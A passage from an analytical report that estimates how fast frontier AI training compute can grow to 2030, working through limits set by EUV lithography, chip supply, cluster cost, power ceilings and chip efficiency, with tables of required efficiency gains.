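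75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Making one gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 EUV lithography machines a full year. The industry had 250–300 of these machines at the start of 2026, and Patel expects ASML to deliver about 70 that year, 80 the next and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700 by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

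AI companies won't get all of that capacity. Enverus estimates that AI chips took 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will take about 30% by 2030. By Patel's figures, 30% would support 60 GW a year, but Enverus's base case is 25 GW, with a range of 18–35 GW. Enverus may be counting only the chips' power, not the rest of the facility's, since its figure of 1.2 GW for 2023 matches 1.7 million H100s at 700 W each.

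At current growth rates, AI would need all EUV lithography capacity in 2028. If new computing capacity grows 2.5x a year and computing per watt improves about 1.25x a year, annual production of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, must double each year. The number of EUV machines grows only about 1.2x a year, so AI's share of their capacity would have to rise about 1.7x a year from 22% in 2025. This agrees with Patel's view that lithography becomes the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

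More machines would delay the limit only slightly. ASML plans to raise EUV production capacity by about 30% in 2027, according to *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter by capitalregimeintelligence. Even if deliveries grew 30% every year, the industry would have about 900 machines in 2030 instead of 700. ASML can't speed up much more, because each machine needs parts from thousands of suppliers, including about 18 nearly perfect mirrors made by a small specialised workforce at Zeiss.

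Better use of each machine might help more. Patel leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, and he thinks a future memory design with vertically stacked cells would store far more bits per EUV pass. He thinks chipmakers could also go back to older processes that don't use EUV if demand gets desperate enough, but those chips would use more power and would have to exchange more data with one another, which slows them down.

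Other forecasts of a slowdown add less independent evidence than their number suggests. Europe 2031 attributes its projected slowdown to 1.25x a year mainly to EUV limits, but an earlier draft of its forecast shows that the rate came from extending a curve. Europe 2031 fitted the curve to an unpublished AI Futures Project projection of 300 GW by 2030, which gave 373 GW a year later.

Europe 2031 then checked the total against Patel's machine count, assuming that AI gets half of all EUV capacity. That share would allow 390–430 GW of new AI capacity from 2026 to 2031. With Enverus's 30% share, the machines could supply only about 235–260 GW, and the forecast would be too high unless the machines get faster.

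Chip supply has grown faster than Epoch AI's 2024 report projected. The report estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) would be available for training by 2030, enough for a single run of 9e29 FLOP. Its central assumption was that production would grow 30–100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and memory. At current growth, the world's total stock would pass 100 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2027. Even if only half of all chips were used for training, the training stock would reach that level in 2028.

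### Shares of the world's compute

The largest developers use less of the world's compute than you might expect from their prominence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of their use in December 2025. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
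| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is among the more reliable ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts this capacity to computing power by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia sold each year.

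A company's share grows by its own growth factor divided by the world's. The time before it reaches some maximum share is therefore:

years = ln(maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(company growth ÷ world growth)

Suppose OpenAI starts with 11% of the world's compute and can get at most a quarter, while the world's stock grows 2.5x a year. If OpenAI's compute grew 3x a year, it would reach that limit in about four and a half years, in mid-2030. At 4x it would take less than two years, and at 5x a little over one.

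OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they increase their share of AI compute by outbidding other customers. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and rental prices for AI chips have risen about 30% during the year. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of them need that compute for their own models.

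A developer can also give its largest training run a larger share of its existing compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. If experiments still took most of the research half, as they had in 2024, final training runs took less than a quarter of the total. Dean had assumed 40% for training runs and about 5% for experiments, which may be why his forecast for the largest run was too high. Raising the share for final training runs from a quarter to a half would give a one-time doubling of the compute for a run.

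The combined effect of these limits depends on the growth rate. The next table extends Grok 4's compute for five years, to mid-2030, and shows the cluster needed for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. In the slowdown case, the world's chip stock grows 2.5x in 2027 and then 1.7x a year, the product of Dean's 1.25x for chip output and 1.35x for better chips. The stock in mid-2030 would then be about 490 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.3 billion without a slowdown.

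| Growth a year | Training compute | H100-equivalents needed | Share of world stock, slowdown | Share, no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.2e29 FLOP | 40M | 8% | 3% |
| 4x | 5.1e29 FLOP | 170M | 34% | 13% |
| 5x | 1.6e30 FLOP | 510M | Over 100% | 39% |

If the leading company had a fifth of the world's compute and used half of it for one run, the run would get 10% of the world's compute. Growth of 3x a year would need no more than that share in both cases. Growth of 4x would need chip output to keep growing at its current rate and a share slightly above 10%, while 5x looks infeasible. A 180-day run would need half as many chips, which would make 4x easier to reach but wouldn't make 5x feasible.

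### What a frontier cluster would cost

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Spending therefore has to grow by the growth in compute divided by 1.49. For compute growth of 5x a year:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4x a year

That is close to the 3.5x a year at which Epoch AI finds training costs have been rising.

The 1.49x rate may be too high for a long projection. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the period used to calculate the rate ends just after a large gain. Epoch AI puts the historical rate at about 1.3x.

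Colossus provides a starting price. Its hardware cost about $35,000 per H100, so a cluster able to train Grok 4 in 90 days would have cost about $5.7 billion. These are the equivalent costs for mid-2030, in 2025 dollars:

| Compute growth a year | Spending growth a year | Cluster cost at 1.49x | Cluster cost at 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.0x | $190B | $370B |
| 4x | 2.7x | $790B | $1.6T |
| 5x | 3.4x | $2.4T | $4.8T |

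Buildings and power equipment would add to these figures. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $35 billion when it had 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each.

Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on all its capital projects in 2026, so one very large company could afford the cheapest cluster in the table. The cluster for 4x growth would cost more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend that year, which Tom's Hardware put at about $725 billion. The cluster for 5x growth would cost more than twice the world's annual spending on AI infrastructure, which was approaching $1 trillion.

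Each training run accounts for only part of a cluster's cost, because a company can use the chips for several years. Patel estimates that Anthropic was paying $13–14 billion a year to rent computing equipment that cost about $50 billion to build. At that ratio, renting the 2030 cluster for 90 days would cost about $13 billion for 3x growth, $53 billion for 4x and $160 billion for 5x.

Developers' revenue has grown fast enough to make the first two amounts conceivable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Dean had expected the leading company to reach $50 billion by the end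 of the year. But a 90-day run costing $160 billion would exceed both companies' combined annualised revenue.

The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. Their capital spending has grown about 1.7x a year, which multiplied by 1.49 gives 2.5x, the same as the measured growth in new computing capacity. By mid-2026, capital spending at the five largest was on course to overtake the cash their businesses generate, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To sustain that growth in spending, they would need revenue to grow much faster, or would have to borrow or sell shares.

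Investors are also unlikely to commit the money for several years of growth at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will fund one expansion, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so the time between funding decisions also increases.

Once the leading developers can't increase their share, the whole industry's spending has to grow as fast as theirs. For compute to grow 4x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

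## The efficiency gains that 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x growth would each require

If the largest training run can draw 8 GW in 2030, delivered efficiency has to improve by about 18% a year for compute to grow 3x a year, 57% for 4x and 96% for 5x. The efficiency of AI chips has improved by 26–40% a year. EPRI's high scenario, which adds a switch to 8-bit numbers, reaches 52%. At those rates, 3x is easily achievable, 4x is slightly out of reach and 5x is far out of reach, but fairly small changes in the assumptions would change the result for 4x.

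### Solving the equation for efficiency

The calculation fixes the power supply and the length of runs, then solves for what remains:

efficiency growth = compute growth ÷ (power growth × duration growth)

The calculations start from Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, and cover five years of growth, to early 2030. xAI trained Grok 3 in a data centre with a capacity of about 150 MW, and EPRI thought it unlikely that any model released by August 2025 had needed substantially more power. In the calculations, training runs lengthen by 15% a year, the middle of EPRI's range. This would double Grok 3's 90–120 days to six to eight months, just under the estimated economic limit of 8.6 months.

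With a ceiling of 5 GW, power can grow 33-fold in five years, or 2.02x a year. For compute to grow 4x a year:

4 ÷ (2.02 × 1.15) = 1.72

Efficiency therefore has to improve by 72% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings and compares each result with the reference rates of 26%, 40% and 52%.

| Compute growth a year | 2 GW | 5 GW | 8 GW | 10 GW | 16 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
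| 2x | 4% (under 26%) | No gain needed | No gain needed | No gain needed | No gain needed |
| 3x | 55% (over 52%) | 29% (under 40%) | 18% (under 26%) | 13% (under 26%) | 3% (under 26%) |
| 4x | 107% (over 52%) | 72% (over 52%) | 57% (over 52%) | 50% (under 52%) | 37% (under 40%) |
| 5x | 159% (over 52%) | 116% (over 52%) | 96% (over 52%) | 88% (over 52%) | 71% (over 52%) |

Growth of 2x a year requires almost no efficiency gains, even at a site the size of those due in 2028. Growth of 3x requires ordinary chip progress and a power supply somewhere above 5 GW. For 4x, a developer would need either 16 GW and the faster of the two chip trends, or 10 GW and nearly all the efficiency gains in EPRI's high scenario. Growth of 5x would require faster efficiency gains than anyone has measured over several years, even at the highest power ceiling in the table.

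The 26% and 40% are growth rates for chip efficiency, while the table gives delivered efficiency. The two grow at the same rate only if utilisation and overhead stay the same.

Past training runs offer a more direct comparison. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that the energy used for frontier training has grown about 3x a year. Compute grew about 4.2x a year, so compute per joule rose about 40% a year. That matches the 40% rate, but it includes the effect of past changes in number format and depends on the compute trend chosen. The gain would be 33% if compute grew 4x a year and 67% if it grew 5x.

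Company-wide estimates for 2026 imply a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's power capacity will each grow 2.5–3x during the year, and infers that their computing capacity will grow about 4x. This implies an efficiency gain of 33–60%, while the companies were still adding Blackwell chips to fleets with many older ones.

If chip efficiency improves 26% a year and lower-precision numbers add a 1.5x gain spread over five years, the combined rate is 37% a year. That makes 40% a reasonable, if slightly generous, central case. A rate of 52% requires the full theoretical doubling from 8-bit training.

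### The growth that each efficiency rate supports

Multiplying power, duration and efficiency growth together gives the fastest compute growth that a power supply can support.

| Efficiency gain a year | 2 GW | 5 GW | 8 GW | 10 GW | 16 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.4x | 2.9x | 3.2x | 3.4x | 3.7x |
| 40% | 2.7x | 3.2x | 3.6x | 3.7x | 4.1x |
| 52% | 2.9x | 3.5x | 3.9x | 4.0x | 4.4x |

Most of the growth rates in the table are between 3x and 4x a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, 5 GW of power supports 3.2x annual growth and 10 GW supports 3.7x, so doubling the power supply adds only 0.5 to the annual growth factor.

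Those results are based on growth rates, so an error in the starting point would affect all of them. Starting from a specific cluster avoids this. Epoch AI calculated that 10 GW of Blackwell chips running for 100 days at 30% utilisation would perform 5e28 FLOP. Grok 3 used about 4e26 FLOP, so growth of 4x a year would take the largest training run to 4.1e29 FLOP by early 2030, about eight times what that cluster could perform.

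If the run were doubled to 200 days, efficiency would still have to improve about fourfold. Chips would take six years to improve that much at 26% a year, and a little over four years at 40%. Blackwell began shipping in late 2024, and a model released in early 2030 would probably be trained on chips that first shipped in 2028, so even at 40% a year, developers would fall just short of the fourfold gain.

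However, Epoch AI's 30% is a share of the 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 19–22% on that measure. At 20%, the remaining gap would be sixfold.

More power than the middle ceiling of 8 GW is possible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts its data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that meant 12 GW, a single run using half of it would have 6 GW two years ahead of schedule. Although OpenAI has obvious reasons to plan for more power than it gets, and Epoch AI projects just over 9 GW for the Stargate sites by 2029, the 10 GW column is not far-fetched.

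### Starting from GPT-6 Astra instead

Grok 3 is an old starting point by late 2026, and the best replacement is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The article calls them server racks, but a rack holds 72 chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same figure for individual chips. He said it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips.

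Neither gave a power figure. Epoch AI's 10 GW design allows 2,700 watts per Blackwell chip, including overhead, or 270 MW for 100,000 chips. The original plan for OpenAI's Abilene site, 1.2 GW for 400,000 chips, implies 300 MW for the same number. Both estimates are minimums, because OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips.

Public databases don't yet show a run of this size. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the records in Epoch AI's model database, where the highest power draw as of August 2026 was "over one hundred megawatts".

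If 270 MW is about right, the power of the largest known run grew only about 1.45x a year between Grok 3 and Astra, well below the historical 2.2x. To still reach 5 GW by early 2030, a developer would have to increase power 2.3x a year from Astra onwards. Faster growth in power reduces the efficiency gains needed. For training compute to grow 4x a year from Astra, efficiency would have to improve by 48% a year at 5 GW, compared with 72% a year from Grok 3.

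Part of the improvement is only apparent, because compute seems to have fallen behind too. If Grok 3's training run were repeated on the same number of Blackwell chips, for the same length of time and at the same utilisation, it would use about 9e26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 2.3 times as much compute. Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double that. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest 2026 models, which is within this range.

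If training compute had grown 4x a year from Grok 3, it would have reached 3.6e27 FLOP by September 2026. Even at 40% of their peak 8-bit throughput, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have needed almost eight months to do that much computation. Actual growth since Grok 3 has probably been closer to 2x a year.

A developer starting from Astra could therefore resume growth at the chosen rate and accept a smaller run in 2030, or try to reach the compute that the same rate would have produced from Grok 3. The last column of the next table uses the forum estimate for Astra.

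| Compute growth a year | Ceiling | Gain needed from Grok 3 | From Astra, resuming the rate | From Astra, catching up by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5 GW | 29% | 11% | 31% |
| 3x | 10 GW | 13% | None | 7% |
| 4x | 5 GW | 72% | 48% | 99% |
| 4x | 10 GW | 50% | 21% | 63% |
| 5x | 5 GW | 116% | 85% | 176% |
| 5x | 10 GW | 88% | 51% | 126% |

Growth of 4x a year looks much easier if it starts in September 2026, and at 10 GW it would require smaller efficiency gains than the slower chip trend provides. But the 2030 training run would be only about a third as large as on the original path. Returning to that path would require compute to grow 5.4x a year for more than three years.

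The first target better matches the phrase "4x a year from now on", while the second better tests whether the long-run trend can continue to 2030. Astra's compute is uncertain enough to change the last column substantially. If the true figure were three times the forum estimate, the run would already have been on the 4x path and no catch-up would be needed.

OpenAI's next cluster may restore some of the lost growth. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online, which would need about 1.1 GW at 2,700 watts each. A single training run using all of them in 2028 would draw power at the low end of the 1–2 GW that EPRI expects for that year.

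### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 6 GW

Epoch AI made the same kind of calculation in 2024, but it fixed efficiency and solved for power. It began with Llama 3.1 405B, a 4e25 FLOP run on a 27 MW cluster, and projected that a frontier run in 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much compute. It expected three savings:

- Chips would become 4 times as efficient, because peak speed per watt had improved about 1.28x a year since 2010.
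- A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training would double efficiency.
- Runs would become 3 times as long, because they had been lengthening by 20% a year.

Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold:

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208, and 208 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. That amounts to compute growing 4.1x a year from mid-2024 to mid-2030, with efficiency improving by 41%, runs lengthening by 20% and power growing 2.4x each year.

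That seems to conflict with the 72% a year that 4x growth needs at 5 GW only because the two calculations start from different runs. Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B and came out seven months later, which put it well above what 4x annual growth would have reached by then. From Grok 3, compute has to grow only about 3.1x a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by mid-2030. Epoch AI's result is therefore better evidence that compute can grow about 3x a year from Grok 3 than that it can grow 4x a year.

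Later measurements make two of the three savings look optimistic. If number formats contribute 1.5x instead of 2x, the run needs 7.5 GW. If runs also become only twice as long, it needs about 11 GW. Epoch AI wrote that a 5 GW campus could support a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030, but only if the run lasted more than 300 days, which is longer than most estimates of the economic limit.

The estimate has no uncertainty range and keeps utilisation and facility overhead constant. Epoch AI estimated power supply separately, and its central figure of 8 GW for one developer would cover the 6 GW. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP was likely feasible and that power would probably limit anything much larger.

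### EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast of 4–16 GW

The 2025 white paper replaced the single values with ranges:

| Factor | Range a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6–4.9x, centred on 4.2x | 90% interval for the trend since 2018 |
| Efficiency | 33–52% | Average of two chip trends, without and with a doubling from 8-bit numbers |
| Run length | 10–20% | Judgement that growth will slow from 26–50% |

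The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew one value at random from each range, divided compute growth by the other two, and repeated this many times. The median result was power growth of 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. The middle values give almost the same answer:

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57

The range is narrower than the 2.0x to 3.3x a year that the extreme inputs would give, because three independent inputs are rarely all extreme at once. The high end combines the highest compute growth with the smallest savings, and the low end combines the reverse. If all three input ranges are treated as 90% intervals, compute growth accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the result.

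EPRI's forecast for 2030 also depends on its starting level, and the paper contains three: the 150 MW that Grok 3 needed, the starting point of around 100 MW in early 2025 described in the text, and the trend line's value of only about 80 MW at the beginning of that year. The researchers fitted the trend line to models that ranked among the five largest by compute, then raised it to roughly the 80th percentile so that it would represent the largest runs without depending on a few record-holders.

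| Starting power, early 2025 | 2.2x a year | 2.6x a year | 2.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16 GW |
| 100 MW | 5.2 GW | 12 GW | 21 GW |
| 150 MW | 7.7 GW | 18 GW | 31 GW |

Only the 80 MW row reproduces the published range of 4–16 GW. Starting from Grok 3, the median growth rate leads to 18 GW, more than twice the middle ceiling.

The forecast estimates how much power developers would want but does not model whether utilities could supply it. EPRI says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, and Epoch AI repeats the warning in its own summary of the work, especially for the upper end of the forecast. The simulation bases its range for compute growth entirely on history, so it gives almost no weight to a slowdown caused by cost, disappointing results or scarce chips. EPRI acknowledges that growth of 4x a year must end eventually, "almost certainly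 by the 2030s".

Astra is the first real test of the forecast that power will grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year. Starting from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, that growth would give 300–470 MW by September 2026. Astra used at least 270–300 MW, which is at or just below the bottom of that range. One run is weak evidence, particularly because another company may have trained something larger without disclosing it.

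Extending the historical growth in power requires no assumption about efficiency. EPRI includes such an extrapolation, at 2.2x a year, alongside its main forecast. It also found that the measured power capacity of AI supercomputers grew 1.95x a year. Dividing their 2.5x annual growth in speed by a 33% annual efficiency gain gives 1.88x. *AI in 2030* uses 2.1x and projects about 10 GW for the largest runs by 2030. At that rate, starting from 150 MW, the largest runs would pass 10 GW in autumn 2030, so "by 2030" must mean by the end of that year. Epoch AI also says that runs beyond "low gigawatt" scale may be impossible to organise in time.

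### When one factor changes the others

EPRI's main forecast assumes that developers will build clusters faster to make up for training runs lengthening more slowly. The historical line assumes that they will keep building at the old pace and accept less compute. Starting from 80 MW, the main forecast reaches 9.5 GW in 2030, while the historical line reaches 4.1 GW, less than half as much.

Building at the old pace has a clear effect on compute. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018. If that fell to 15% while clusters grew as before, compute growth would fall from 4.2x to:

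4.2 × 1.15 ÷ 1.5 = 3.2x a year

EPRI calls it debatable whether compute would keep growing 4x a year if runs lengthened by only 10%. Early evidence suggests slower growth, since both power and compute appear to have grown more slowly than the trend between Grok 3 and Astra. But developers built faster between GPT-4 and Grok 3, when run lengths hardly changed.

Better chips may not reduce total power use, since developers may use them to train larger models. EPRI notes that lower-precision numbers raise each chip's output as well as its output per watt. *AI in 2030* points out that AI methods have become orders of magnitude more efficient while total power use has risen enormously, and predicts that this will continue as long as developers have strong reasons to scale up.

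This objection damages a forecast of power demand. It matters much less for the required-efficiency table, where the power supply is fixed in advance, so any gain in efficiency goes into compute. The more serious problem for the table is that the terms in the denominator can work against the efficiency being solved for.

Run length is one example, because faster hardware progress shortens the longest worthwhile run. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the limit is 9.0 months if computation per watt improves by 26% a year, but 7.7 months if it improves by 57%, the rate needed for 4x growth at 8 GW. A run that started at 120 days and lengthened by 15% a year would pass the 7.7-month limit by 2030. This makes the demanding cells slightly harder to reach than they look.

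More power can also lower utilisation, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and failures. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30% over the five years, chips and facilities would have to improve by 66% a year instead of 57%.

Efficiency could improve somewhat faster than the measured trends if power becomes scarce enough that buyers will pay for extra silicon to save energy. They had little reason to do so in the period those trends cover. No source gives a measurement of how much faster, and the gain may be limited because chips are also expensive and scarce.

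### Efficiency gains that arrive one generation at a time

A developer gets most of its efficiency gain when it replaces one generation of chips with the next, so progress is less smooth than an annual rate suggests. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, and moving from the H100 to the B200 raised 16-bit efficiency 1.59-fold.

Grok 3 used H100s. If a run released in early 2030 used chips three generations newer, each with a gain of that size, efficiency would have risen fourfold, or 32% a year. If the third generation arrived too late for that run, efficiency would have risen 2.5-fold, or 20% a year. At 5 GW, 3x growth would be possible with the fourfold gain but not with the 2.5-fold gain.

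Rubin's gains are mostly in low-precision arithmetic. Based on Nvidia's specification for a whole site, a Rubin facility is about 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 facility when both use 16-bit numbers.

Rubin's 8-bit peak is another 4.4 times as high, but only some of the training work speeds up. If the multiplications that speed up take between a quarter and two-thirds of the training time, a run would be 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast. The total improvement over Grok 3's hardware would then be 3x to 5x.

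| Run released | Hardware | Efficiency relative to Grok 3 | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | Rubin | 3–5x | 44–70% |
| Early 2030 | Rubin | 3–5x | 24–38% |
| Early 2030 | A successor 1.59 times as efficient | 4.7–7.9x | 37–51% |

Measuring progress in 2028, soon after the first large Rubin runs, might suggest that efficiency was improving fast enough for 4x growth at 8 GW. Measured two years later, the same chip would represent progress no faster than the historical trend. The last row is the best case for 4x growth at the middle ceilings, and its top value just meets the 50% needed at 10 GW. This case depends on Nvidia's specification for a site, which real sites may not match, and on a successor that ships early enough to fill a very large cluster by 2029.

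### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows how the 4x case at 8 GW, which needs efficiency gains of 57% a year, changes when one input is varied at a time. The run-length values range from no growth to the fastest growth that stays within the economic limit. The power ceilings are the low and high estimates for 2030.

| Input | Central value | Easier value | Gain needed | Harder value | Gain needed |
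|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 4x | 3x | 18% | 5x | 96% |
| Power ceiling | 8 GW | 20 GW | 31% | 3 GW | 91% |
| Date of reaching the ceiling | Early 2030 | Early 2029 | 29% | Early 2031 | 79% |
| Run length, growth a year | 15% | 24% | 46% | 0% | 81% |
| Starting power | 150 MW | 80 MW | 38% | – | – |
| Utilisation at the end | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 66% |

The target for compute growth matters most, followed by the power ceiling. Compute growth applies in full every year, while a larger ceiling counts only once and spreads over five years. Doubling the power supply therefore lowers the required efficiency factor by just 13%. Raising the target from 4x to 5x increases it by 25%, and to offset that the developer would need three times as much power:

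(5 ÷ 4)⁵ ≈ 3.1

If supply reaches its ceiling a year late, efficiency gains must cover another year of 4x growth, which raises the required gain from 57% to 79%. Delays to grid connections and turbines can therefore raise the requirement about as much as a smaller supply would.

Training runs could realistically stop getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months, which is shorter than Grok 3's run. With no growth in run length, the efficiency gains needed for 3x growth at 8 GW would rise from 18% a year to 35%, close to the central figure of 37%, and 4x growth would need 81%.

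Efficiency matters more than it appears to in these tables, because the small differences between annual rates compound over five years. The final table keeps the 15% growth in run length and shows the power that the largest run would need in early 2030, starting from Grok 3.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency +26% | Efficiency +40% | Efficiency +52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.8 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.3 GW |
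| 3x | 5.7 GW | 3.4 GW | 2.2 GW |
| 4x | 24 GW | 14 GW | 9.4 GW |
| 5x | 73 GW | 43 GW | 29 GW |

Training would need 1.7 times as much power under the 26% chip trend as under the 40% trend. For 3x growth, the 40% trend would require one very large campus, and the 26% trend would require a campus plus several linked sites. A developer might manage either. For 4x growth, the two trends would require 14 GW and 24 GW, and the second figure exceeds even the high ceiling of 20 GW. For 5x growth, the lowest figure in the row is about as much power as all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025.
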